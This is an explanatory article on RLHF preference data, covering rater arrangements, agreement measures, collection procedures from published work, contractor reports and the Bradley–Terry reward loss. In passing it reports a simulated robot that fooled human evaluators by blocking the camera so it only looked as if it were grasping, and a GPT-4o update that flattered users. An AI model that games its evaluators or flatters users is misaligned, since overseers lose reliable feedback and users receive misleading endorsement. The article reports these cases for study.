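# Human preference data for reward models, and the limits of relying on a single rater

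## What preference data is and what "single-rater" can mean

Preference data record which AI responses people prefer. Usually, a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one, and a dataset contains thousands of these choices. Developers use them to train language models, the kind of AI behind chat assistants, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a separate model, called the reward model, to predict the human choices, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model rates highly.

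The people who judge responses are called raters, labelers, annotators or contractors. Some datasets use dozens of raters, and a few use just one. Even when there are dozens, often only one of them judges each comparison. This saves money but makes it unclear how much a judgement reflects the response and how much it reflects the rater.

AI models now do some of the judging too. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown. Lambert adds that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Outsiders therefore depend heavily on older papers and a few public datasets.

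### Easier to judge than to define

A program can check whether a sum is right or whether code runs, but nobody has a comparable test for whether an explanation is clear or advice is tactful. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each written by a different 2025 chatbot, and asks which is better. Most readers will have a favourite within a minute, but few could write down a rule that picks the same winner and still works on the next pair.

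The same gap appeared in robotics before anyone applied the method to chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a method for goals that people can recognise but may not be able to demonstrate. To teach a simulated hopping robot to do a backflip, they had a person watch pairs of one- to two-second clips and choose the clip that looked more like a backflip. About 900 choices, made in under an hour, were enough to train the robot. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), calls the backflip "simple to judge but challenging to specify". The team also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, using backward roll, height and a few other quantities, but the robot trained with it flipped less elegantly.

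For text, the older alternative to preference data was to train the model to reproduce what people wrote. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) objected that this kind of training treats an invented fact and a harmless choice of synonym as the same sort of error. Automatic scores for summaries tracked human judgement poorly, so the team asked people to judge the summaries.

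Asking for a choice between two responses also works better than asking for a grade. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, notes that a rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can still confidently pick the better of two. Christiano and colleagues reported that, in practice, people's comparisons were much more consistent than their scores.

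### The pipeline, followed through one prompt

Take an invented case. A user writes: "My neighbour's dog barks all night. What should I do?"

The developer starts with a language model already trained on a large body of text and on example answers that people wrote, and then collects prompts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) took most of their prompts for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, from customers of OpenAI's service and had contractors write others. Suppose the dog prompt is one of the prompts collected. A language model generates text piece by piece, with some randomness, so running it twice on this prompt gives two different responses, both of them sound advice in this case. Response A takes three sentences to suggest speaking to the neighbour in the afternoon, assuming they don't know about the barking,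 and opening with a friendly line, which it supplies. Response B fills a page and recommends a diary of the barking, then a conversation, a letter, mediation and finally a complaint to the council.

A rater sees the two responses side by side and picks A, thinking that someone who hasn't slept wants one thing to do tomorrow. The dataset gains one row, which holds the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. The row usually omits the rater's reason, so it would look the same if the rater had picked A for its friendly tone. The choice shows only that the rater preferred A to B, and as Lambert points out, both responses in a pair can be wrong. The choice also depends on what the developer asked for. Ouyang and colleagues describe their model as aligned to the preferences of paid contractors, shaped by instructions that the researchers wrote.

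Developers usually build the reward model from a copy of the language model, replacing the last layer, which outputs words, with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts this model until chosen responses tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. Suppose it gives A a reward of 1.2 and B a reward of 0.4. Only the gap matters, because the zero point is arbitrary. A standard formula called the Bradley–Terry model converts the gap of 0.8 into a 69% chance that a rater would pick A, so the rewards are a prediction about raters. If raters have mostly favoured short practical answers, the model will also give high rewards to such answers about leaking taps and late trains, including on prompts that no rater saw.

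The last stage trains the model that writes the responses, called the policy in RLHF. Raters play no part in this stage. If the dog prompt comes up again, the policy writes a new response and the reward model gives it a score, say 1.5. An algorithm (proximal policy optimisation, in these early systems) then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable, and the process repeats with other prompts.

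Developers also subtract a penalty as the policy drifts from its starting model, partly because the reward model has only learned from the kind of text raters compared. In their main runs, Stiennon and colleagues set this penalty at 0.05 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for the response. If the new policy is 55 times as likely as the starting model to write that two-sentence reply, the logarithm is about 4, so the penalty is 0.2 and the reward drops from 1.5 to 1.3. After enough training, the developer can collect new comparisons of the improved policy's responses and repeat the process.

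Reward models are used because reinforcement learning on text can consume millions of samples, more than people can rate. The writer Gwern remarks in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, an account of a home experiment from 2019 and 2020, that no one is patient enough to rate millions of snippets. A reward model trained on a few thousand human choices can grade as many samples as the policy produces. In the robotics and video-game work of Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. This saves human labour because each judgement influences the grades of many samples, but the rater's quirks influence those grades too.

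### Three arrangements behind one phrase

"Single rater" can describe at least three ways of producing a dataset. Each loses different information, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

In single-label collection, many raters take part but only one of them judges each comparison. This was the normal arrangement in the papers that established RLHF for language models. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and, to reduce costs, had most comparisons judged by only one of them. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so that they could get through more comparisons. Some public datasets share the design. In PRISM, each conversation belongs to one participant, so *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a study of how much the choice of raters matters, could not use it to compare raters because no two of them judged the same item. Single-label collection doesn't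 show whether people would disagree about a particular comparison. The dog prompt went to a contractor who likes brevity. A colleague who had been through a long dispute with a neighbour might have picked B, and the dataset would then record the opposite preference, with nothing to mark it as contested. The dataset as a whole still mixes many people's tastes, and the developer could estimate how often raters differ overall by having several of them judge a small shared set of comparisons.

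In a single-rater dataset, by contrast, one person judges every comparison. Clear examples are rare in published work. The backflip experiment comes close, but while OpenAI described one human evaluator in its announcement, the paper attributes the feedback to "the authors". Gwern's music experiment also appears to rest on one person's judgements, about 7,400 in total. In a blind test, the trained model's pieces won only 93 of 210 comparisons against the untrained model's. Gwern mainly suspected too few ratings, and the experiment's design could not show whether relying on one rater contributed.

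A single-rater dataset provides no way to separate the quality of a response from the taste of the person judging it. If a contractor who likes brevity judges every pair, shorter responses keep winning across thousands of prompts, and the reward model learns brevity as though it were quality. The damage depends on the task. People probably differ little over what a backflip looks like, so one rater may stand in for most others. They probably differ more over what makes good advice about neighbours, so one rater's judgments are less likely to represent other people's.

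The remaining arrangement starts from plenty of raters and ends with one label. Several people judge the same comparison, and the developer reduces their judgements to an aggregated label by majority vote or averaging. Suppose five raters judge the dog prompt and three prefer A. The training file then records "A", exactly as it would if all five had. What aggregation loses is the size and pattern of the disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, describe majority voting as standard practice and found that reward models trained on such labels strongly favour one response even where the raters had split. (Training on every individual label did not cure this by itself.)

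In this arrangement, unlike the other two, the missing information once existed, and whoever kept the individual judgements can still publish them. HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset with three to five raters per pair, first came out with only aggregated scores, but Zhang and colleagues later released the individual ones. MultiPref has four raters per comparison, two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts, so Jha could compare the two groups directly. Jha advises dataset builders to keep each rater's labels.

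A developer worried about "the single-rater problem" needs to know which problem they have. A second opinion on each comparison helps with single-label collection, and with a single-rater dataset if a different person gives it. It doesn't help with aggregated labels if only the result of the vote is kept.

### Agreement rate and kappa

When two people have judged the same comparisons, the simplest measure of their agreement is the agreement rate, the share of those comparisons on which they chose the same response. Ouyang and colleagues reported a rate of about 73% for their contractors. The rate also depends on how a study treats ties. Stiennon and colleagues left out every comparison on which either person was indifferent, and a study that counts ties as a third answer will get a different rate from the same raters.

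An agreement rate of 73% sounds better than it is, because two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Kappa corrects for this. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey of such measures, explain the idea as a ratio: the agreement found beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could find beyond chance. With observed agreement *A*ₒ and chance agreement *A*ₑ,

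κ = (*A*ₒ − *A*ₑ) / (1 − *A*ₑ).

When both raters choose the left-hand response half the time and the right-hand response half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. An agreement rate of 73% then gives

κ = (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.46.

The two raters achieved a little under half of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means the raters agree less often than expected by chance.

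The correction for chance depends on how common each answer is and how many answers are possible. Artstein and Poesio describe two people sorting items, 95% of which belong in one category. If both assign labels at random in those proportions, they agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance. If "tie" is added as a third answer and all three are equally common, chance agreement falls to a third, and the same 73% now gives a kappa of about 0.6. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing among these measures, James (2026) therefore treats agreement as an indicator that depends on context, and warns that scores from different measures are not always comparable.

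Researchers can also measure one person's agreement with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants repeated some of their comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but the check is useful because self-agreement is the only kind of agreement a lone rater can measure without help.

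All of these figures measure consistency, not correctness. Low agreement need not mean that anyone made a mistake, since the two people who disagree about the dog prompt may each be right about what they would want to read. High agreement doesn't prove that the raters are right either. As Artstein and Poesio write, two observers "may well share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong". For example, two raters who independently always pick the longer response will agree on every comparison, and they can do this without reading either response. If the software shuffles which response appears on the left, their kappa will be a perfect 1.

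Confidence can have the same effect as length in that example. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a rater may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. If most raters do so, their agreement will be high and the reward model will learn to favor confidence. OpenAI reported that in the robotics work, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only looked like grasping, and the human evaluators approved. More evaluators watching through the same camera would probably have approved too. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

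## How ratings are collected: published procedures and reports from rating work

An early attempt at OpenAI to train summarising models on human choices went partly wrong, largely because of how the team collected those choices. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, sent summaries of news articles and Reddit posts to Scale AI, a company that supplies data workers, and trained models on up to 60,000 of the workers' choices. The news model copied whole sentences from the article 98% of the time, yet workers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 84% of the articles. The team had instructed workers to penalise inaccuracy but hadn't mentioned copying, and a copied sentence is nearly always accurate. The researchers suspected that some workers were mainly checking for copying, which is quick to do.

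The researchers failed to catch this partly because workers were judging the model's output while it was still training. By the time a quality check identified a poor worker, some of that worker's choices could already have been used to train the reward model. In one overnight run, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward, and the model learned to write the sexually explicit text that workers had been told to mark down. The researchers were asleep, and the workers had no way to stop the run.

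### One procedure from start to finish

In the follow-up project, Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons in large batches between training runs and dealt with the raters directly. Their appendix describes the process in unusual detail.

The researchers first judged many pairs of summaries themselves. They hired a few people to do the same, discussed the disagreements, and then wrote instructions for a larger group. The instructions list six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance: it captures the essence of the post, is clear, is accurate, serves the same purpose as the post, is concise, and matches its style. The instructions give no formula for trading one quality against another. Raters were to learn how to make those trade-offs through practice and feedback.

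The researchers recruited raters through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. Recruits started with paid training on a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept recruits who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with them. They paid by the hour, so nobody earned more by rushing.

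The agreement threshold removes careful people whose taste differs from the researchers', as well as careless people. Stiennon and colleagues openly defined the task as producing summaries that were good by their own judgement, and hired raters because they couldn't do enough comparisons themselves. A pool of raters selected this way is less varied than readers might expect from its size.

In the main task, a rater first read the summaries without the original post and wrote down what each seemed to mean, in notes the researchers called "naive interpretations". Someone who has just read the post can fill in the gaps in a bad summary without noticing. For example, one summary in the data, of a post about fleas, says that "Comfortis is not a long term solution", and a reader who hasn't seen the post has to guess that Comfortis is a flea treatment. The rater then read the post and used a 9-point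 scale to show how confident they were that one summary was better than the other.

Most comparisons went to only one rater. But 10% to 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could see how often raters agreed and show them where they didn't. Raters discussed hard comparisons in a chat room, and the researchers held office hours and sometimes video calls. The researchers dismissed the weakest performers and kept the good ones for the length of the project.

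The researchers also judged some of the comparisons themselves. They used these judgments to work out, for each rater, the confidence level above which they expected that rater to agree with them 80% of the time. A 7 could therefore count as confident from a cautious rater but not from a bolder one. They used these thresholds to choose comparisons for testing competing reward models.

The researchers' last safeguard was a check for drift in raters' standards over months of work. Most batches included some comparisons between summaries from one fixed model and summaries by the Reddit users who wrote the posts. Neither source was changing, so a change in how often one beat the other would have suggested a change in the raters. That rate stayed roughly constant, but because it was an average over all raters, it could have missed two raters drifting in opposite directions. The check doesn't require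 a second person, so someone rating alone could also use it.

### Other formats, and the work they involve

Ziegler and colleagues showed raters four responses at a time and asked them to pick the best. When the responses are summaries of a post, a rater reads the post once whether there are two summaries or four, so offering four makes better use of that reading. However, the answer doesn't show how the rater would rank the other three.

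They had tried scores from 1 to 10 earlier but gave them up. Good raters often used the scale differently, so their scores needed adjusting before anyone could combine them. Scores bunched around values such as 7 and 8, and a worker who followed a simple strategy could get past the quality filter. Scores also drifted during training as raters got used to the changing model.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine responses to each prompt to save time. Ranking four responses gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36, so the roughly 33,000 training prompts produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons.

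That total is much larger than the number of independent judgements behind it. Suppose a contractor dislikes bulleted lists and ranks nine responses, four of which use them. Twenty of the 36 pairs compare a list with ordinary prose, so this one dislike could decide more than half of the comparisons from that prompt. Ouyang and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they shuffled all the pairs together for training. The reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from each prompt together.

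InstructGPT tended to hedge. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. The researchers suspected that this came partly from instructing contractors to reward humility about what a model knows. Every contractor worked from those instructions, so hiring more contractors wouldn't have removed the effect.

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022), Anthropic had raters hold the conversations themselves. A rater typed a message, saw two replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. For a separate dataset, raters tried to provoke bad behaviour from the model and picked the more harmful reply.

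A person who chooses between replies in a live conversation has the advantage of knowing what they asked for, whereas InstructGPT's contractors mostly judged responses to other people's prompts and had to infer what those people wanted. But the chosen reply becomes part of the conversation, so each choice affects the comparisons that follow. Only one person can make these choices. A second rater could read the transcript later, but would have to guess what the first rater wanted.

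For Meta's Llama 2 chat models, Touvron and colleagues (*Llama 2*, 2023) had raters write a prompt, choose between replies from two variants of the model, and say whether the chosen reply was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (a grade that also covered "unsure"). They preferred this simple format because it let them collect the widest range of prompts. They gathered more than a million comparisons in weekly batches, always using replies from recent models, because a reward model becomes less accurate as replies differ more from those it was trained on.

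Touvron and colleagues had raters judge helpfulness and safety under separate guidelines. They left out of the safety data every case in which a rater had preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one, because they believed that people would also prefer the safer reply. This may well be sensible for a safety dataset, but it means the published preference for safe replies results partly from the developer's own rule.

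Raters for Nvidia's *HelpSteer2* dataset scored each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, on a five-point scale recorded as 0 to 4 (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). With separate scores, a rater can record that a response is long without also calling it good or bad. Raters scored the two responses to a prompt one after the other, because early analysis suggested that seeing both helped people place each one on the scale.

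The same task ended with a direct comparison, which the team released some months later. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and a separate option for when neither response is valid. Raters also explained their choice in writing. The comparisons picked up differences that the scores had missed. Among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, raters still showed a consistent preference for one response 45.5% of the time.

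Written reasons explain a rater's choice, which most preference datasets don't do. Ziegler and colleagues suggested something similar in 2019, after they had trouble weighing one flaw against another consistently themselves. They thought two people who disagreed about the worst problem in a summary might still agree that each had found a real one. A stated reason isn't always the real reason for a rating, but developers can check it.

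| Project | What the rater does | What one task produces |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Picks the best of four responses | One winner, with the other three unordered |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Writes notes on the summaries, reads the post, then compares two summaries | One comparison with a confidence level on a 9-point scale |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Ranks four to nine responses | 6 to 36 linked comparisons |
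| Bai and colleagues | Chats with a model and picks one of two replies at each turn | About four comparisons per conversation |
| Touvron and colleagues | Writes a prompt, then picks one of two replies | One comparison with one of four strengths |
| HelpSteer2, by Wang and colleagues | Scores two responses on five qualities | Ten scores |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, by Wang and colleagues | Picks one of six grades and explains the choice | One graded comparison and a written reason |

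### What happens to close calls

Several of these teams stopped raters from declaring a tie. HelpSteer2-Preference did this to keep raters from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder at small differences. Teams later discarded many of the close comparisons. Bai and colleagues left out any comparison in which the worker had chosen the weakest available preference. For a later generation of Meta's models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Dubey et al., 2024) reports training only on pairs that raters had put in the top two of four grades of preference strength.

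HelpSteer2-Preference started with several judgements for each pair of responses and kept the three most similar. It dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three were far apart. It then averaged the three and left out the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero. For example, if two raters think the first response is slightly better and a third thinks the second is slightly better, the average rounds to zero and the pair isn't used to train the reward model.

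Developers have good reason to filter out close comparisons, since noise is most likely there and a reward model may learn more from clear cases. But the strength of one rater's preference measures how sure that person was, not how much people would disagree. Two raters could choose opposite responses to the barking-dog prompt and each mark their choice as significantly better. With one rater per comparison, either judgement would pass the filter and look like a clear case.

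### Why most comparisons get one label

Stiennon and colleagues collected one label per comparison to increase throughput. They released 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries. At three judgements each, the same number of judgements would have covered only about 21,600. They chose single labels knowing that the majority view of three raters matched the researchers' judgement 77% of the time, against 72% for a single rater.

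The researchers also published an example in which seven raters compared two summaries of the same post. In the post, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 writes that she is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress and afraid of breaking down in front of her future mother-in-law. One summary wrongly says she doubts whether to try on dresses at all. The other is accurate but misses most of the post. Four raters chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one. The researchers picked this example because it was hard, so it isn't typical. If only one rater had compared the summaries, the dataset would have held a single verdict, almost equally likely to favor either one, and no sign of the disagreement.

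Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons because of cost. They acknowledge in their paper's limitations section that collecting several labels for each comparison could help identify where contractors disagree, and so where one model is unlikely to suit them all. They add that the average preference may not be the right target in those cases. For example, if a text particularly affects a minority group, a developer may want to give more weight to raters from that group.

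A separate reason for keeping the team to about 40 contractors was that researchers could communicate closely with a small group working full-time. The contractors had passed a screening test that measured, among other things, their agreement with the researchers' rankings. As with the summaries, closer supervision came with a narrower set of raters.

Bai and colleagues selected workers by spot-checking their writing rather than by measuring agreement, guessing that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also be better judges. They mostly left workers to decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller dataset with more checking.

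It was a small crowd, however. At the point when the researchers reviewed their workers, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. The project's datasets eventually held some 162,000 comparisons, so if that share had lasted, each of those 20 people would have supplied about 6,500 on average. At that volume, one person's taste for long answers or a cheerful tone could make a noticeable difference to the whole. (The share may not have lasted, since the group of workers changed as the project went on.)

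Nvidia's first HelpSteer dataset had one rater per response. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues required at least three, because their early tests suggested that agreement between raters was crucial for training. If the three differed by more than two points on helpfulness, two more people scored the response. The number of raters rose from 200 to about 1,000, and Nvidia and its supplier discarded around half of the annotations they collected. The final dataset covers only 10,681 prompts.

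The two OpenAI teams gave practical reasons for using one label per comparison, and neither argued that one label was as informative as several. Their decision could still be right, because on a fixed budget, labeling an old comparison again means labeling one fewer new comparison, and the new label may be more useful.

### Reports from rating work in 2026

These papers describe small teams, or at least teams whose researchers knew something about the raters. More recent information about the leading companies comes mainly from journalists, and the rating work is on a much larger scale.

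*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a report for the technology news site 404 Media, describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and criticise the chatbot's replies. Internal documents show them training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to avoid presenting itself as human. The contractors don't see usernames. OpenAI told Cox that it tries to remove personal information first, but acknowledged that some sensitive details get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review.

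Cox's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), published a week later, cites an internal document according to which OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Some of them review the work of others, and part of their job is to catch people who use AI. They look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. Their instructions forbid AI-detection software as unreliable. The instructions also forbid telling a contractor what made the reviewer suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

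Two contractors told Cox that people had lost their jobs for using AI. Another said they had used it because they "needed a little boost". They showed Cox what they presented as a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which recruits such contractors and employed two of Cox's sources, said that its contracts prohibit using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

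If a contractor asks a chatbot which response is better, the preference data records the chatbot's choice as a human's. Collecting more labels may not help, because if three contractors consult the same chatbot, their agreement could amount to one opinion counted three times. Most of the warning signs also depend on written work, so when a contractor only clicks on A or B, the reviewer has little evidence besides the contractor's speed.

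Cox's fourth source had trained models for various AI companies, and the report doesn't tie this person's conduct to OpenAI. The source said they sometimes chose responses at random without paying attention, and at other times chose the worst response to sabotage the training. They weren't sure it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too.

That reasoning is partly right. If one rater in 300 always picks the worse response and does an average share of the work, about 0.3% of the labels are wrong. The other 299 raters lower the share of wrong labels, but if each comparison goes to one rater, they can't correct the saboteur's labels because they never see those comparisons. If the saboteur were the only rater, every label would be wrong.

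Working conditions can also cause carelessness. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows a writer under the pseudonym Katya, who lost work in content marketing to AI and then took jobs through Mercor. Her first project paused two days after she started, and a manager cancelled it a few days later. The next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, with an induction by video call 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She judged how well a chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable in conversations with real users, many of whom seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English. She worked until she had to sleep because she was afraid that this job would disappear too.

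*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists similar complaints from data workers in the United States, including time pressure, inadequate training and unclear standards for judging their work. The conditions they describe contrast sharply with the paid training and office hours of 2020.

In Katya's first project, which was cancelled, several hundred people were writing questions that a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of the criteria that made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. According to 凤凰网, AI companies have spent billions of dollars on criteria of this kind, because few professional tasks have an objective test like running a piece of code. Criteria are easier to inspect than a bare preference. But if one specialist decides what a good financial analysis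 must contain, that specialist's taste can affect every answer later graded against the list, and a reviewer who checks the list for mistakes may not remove it.

These accounts are good evidence that certain things happen, but not of how often. Cox had internal documents as well as interviews, and Mercor's statement confirms both the ban on AI and the policy of removing people who break it. One contractor said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught, which is too vague to give a rate, and people who contact a reporter may be unhappier than their colleagues. The only source for the story of deliberate sabotage is one anonymous person. None of the reports can show how the bad ratings affected a model, since that would require comparing models trained with and without them.

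Published papers may underreport raters' complaints. Ouyang and colleagues surveyed their contractors and reported that, overall, they enjoyed the task and thought the pay was fair. But only 19 of about 40 replied, and although the survey was anonymous, contractors with grievances might have kept quiet because it came from the people who had hired them.

### Ratings by ordinary users

Developers can also collect ratings from the people who use their models instead of hiring raters. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a public website where visitors talk to two models at once and vote for the better one. By January 2024, the site had collected about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Anthropic's busiest workers, by comparison, probably supplied thousands each. With so few votes per person, no single user can influence the total much, but there is also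 far too little data to identify any one user's preferences. The organisers built the site to rank models, but these votes have the same form as the comparisons that train reward models.

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chatbot collect cruder feedback. The user usually sees only one response, so a thumbs-up shows that they liked it, but not whether another would have been better. Most people don't press either button most of the time, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Still, users know what they wanted, which paid raters often have to guess, and user feedback costs the developer almost nothing.

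In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

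This was the company's own diagnosis, and because the update included several changes, it doesn't establish how much of the sycophancy came from the buttons. But the mechanism is plausible, since someone who has just described a bad plan may well give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that praises it. If many people do this, feedback from millions of them will only make the preference for flattery clearer.

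The tests before release had the same weakness. OpenAI had tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the other results looked good. None of its release checks tested specifically for sycophancy. In this case, the vague worry of a few testers was more accurate than the much larger body of user ratings.

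## How ratings are turned into a training signal

A reward model has to give every response a number, but a preference dataset records only which response won each comparison. Training starts from more or less arbitrary rewards and repeatedly adjusts the model so that its rewards make the recorded choices more probable. The adjustments depend on a loss, a formula that measures how badly a pair of rewards fits a rater's choice. According to the 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the most common loss for reward models still comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

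### From a choice to a loss

In the Bradley–Terry model, every item has a positive strength, and its chance of beating another item is its share of their combined strength. Christiano and colleagues liken this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. If response A has strength *a* and response B has strength *b*,

P(A beats B) = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

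A reward can be negative but a strength can't, so developers treat the reward as the logarithm of the strength. That makes *a* equal to e^(r_A) and *b* equal to e^(r_B). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A) gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

In the barking-dog example, the short response A had a reward of 1.2 and the long response B had 0.4. Their strengths are e^1.2 = 3.32 and e^0.4 = 1.49, so A's share is 3.32 / 4.81, or 0.69.

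A dataset contains thousands of choices. If they are independent, the probability of all of them together is the product of their separate probabilities, and training looks for the rewards that make this product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, which is easier to work with, and changing the sign means that smaller is better. Each comparison then contributes

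loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l),

where r_w is the reward of the preferred response, r_l is the reward of the rejected one, and the logarithm is natural. The rater picked A, so the loss for the dog prompt is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the rater had picked B, it would have been −log 0.31 = 1.17.

Lambert points out that averaging the logarithms is not the same as averaging the probabilities. Averaging the logarithms penalises confident mistakes more heavily. Suppose one reward model gives the recorded choices in two comparisons probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives 0.5 to both. Both models average 0.5, but the product of the probabilities is 0.09 for the first and 0.25 for the second, so the second has the lower loss.

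Labels to which the model gave a low probability have the most influence on training. Each comparison pushes on the two rewards with a force equal to the slope of the loss, which is the probability the model gave to the opposite choice. For the dog prompt, that is 0.31. If the gap between the rewards had already been 3 in favor of the rater's choice, the model would have predicted that choice with 95% confidence, and the push would have been only 0.05. A rater who chose against that gap would produce a push of 0.95, about 20 times as large. The formula is the same whether the model was wrong or the rater misclicked.

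Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, reasoning that people make some mistakes even when the right choice is obvious. If the reward model scores one option 5 points above the other and the person picks the lower-scored one, the loss under the ordinary formula is 5.0. With their assumption it is 2.9, and it can't exceed 3.0, however wide the gap. The loss that Ouyang and colleagues give for InstructGPT doesn't include this assumption.

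### Why developers normalise the rewards

The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 would fit the rater's choice exactly as well as 1.2 and 0.4, so the comparisons don't determine where zero should be. The zero point can also differ between prompts, because raters only compare responses to the same prompt. For example, adding 100 points to the reward for every answer about dogs, but not for answers about tax, wouldn't change the loss.

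A reward means little by itself. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues found that their best model's rewards on a set of test responses ran from −33.5 to 2.7. A response with a reward of −15 was about equally likely to be the better or the worse response in its pair.

Reinforcement learning nevertheless uses the rewards of individual responses, so developers first put them on a convenient scale. Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that example answers written by their contractors had an average reward of zero. Christiano and colleagues gave theirs a mean of zero and a constant spread, noting that the position of the rewards was "underdetermined" by the comparisons. In *Llama 2*, Touvron and colleagues combined the outputs of two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and rescaled the result. They found the rescaling important for stable training and for balancing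 the reward against the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. A penalty of 0.2 matters when rewards are around 1.5, as in the dog example, but would hardly matter if they were around 150. However, shifting every reward by the same amount doesn't remove any arbitrary differences between prompts.

The size of the gaps is less arbitrary than the position of zero. Doubling a gap of 0.8 would raise the predicted probability from 69% to 83%, and the comparisons can show which figure is more accurate. The best-fitting gap is 0.8 if raters choose one sort of response over another 69% of the time, and about 2.9 if they do so 95% of the time. A lone rater with firm habits may therefore produce wider gaps than a group with mixed tastes, even if the responses are no further apart in quality.

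### Training on rankings

When a rater ranks K responses, each response pairs with K − 1 others. Counting each pair once gives K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so InstructGPT gets 6 comparisons from four ranked responses and 36 from nine.

The 36 comparisons taken from one ranking of nine responses overlap. A rater who puts A above B and B above C has already put A above C, so the third comparison adds no information. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking conveys at most as much information as 18 or 19 independent yes-or-no answers, about half of what 36 independent comparisons could convey. The comparisons also come from one person at one sitting, so if that person misreads the prompt, the mistake may affect all 36.

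The overlap also helps explain why InstructGPT's reward model overfitted when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons together. With nine responses, each response appears in eight comparisons, so a single pass through the data could use it to adjust the model eight times. The model was very sensitive to such repetition. More than one pass through the dataset quickly worsened its predictions on new comparisons, although changing the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) by up to 50% made little difference.

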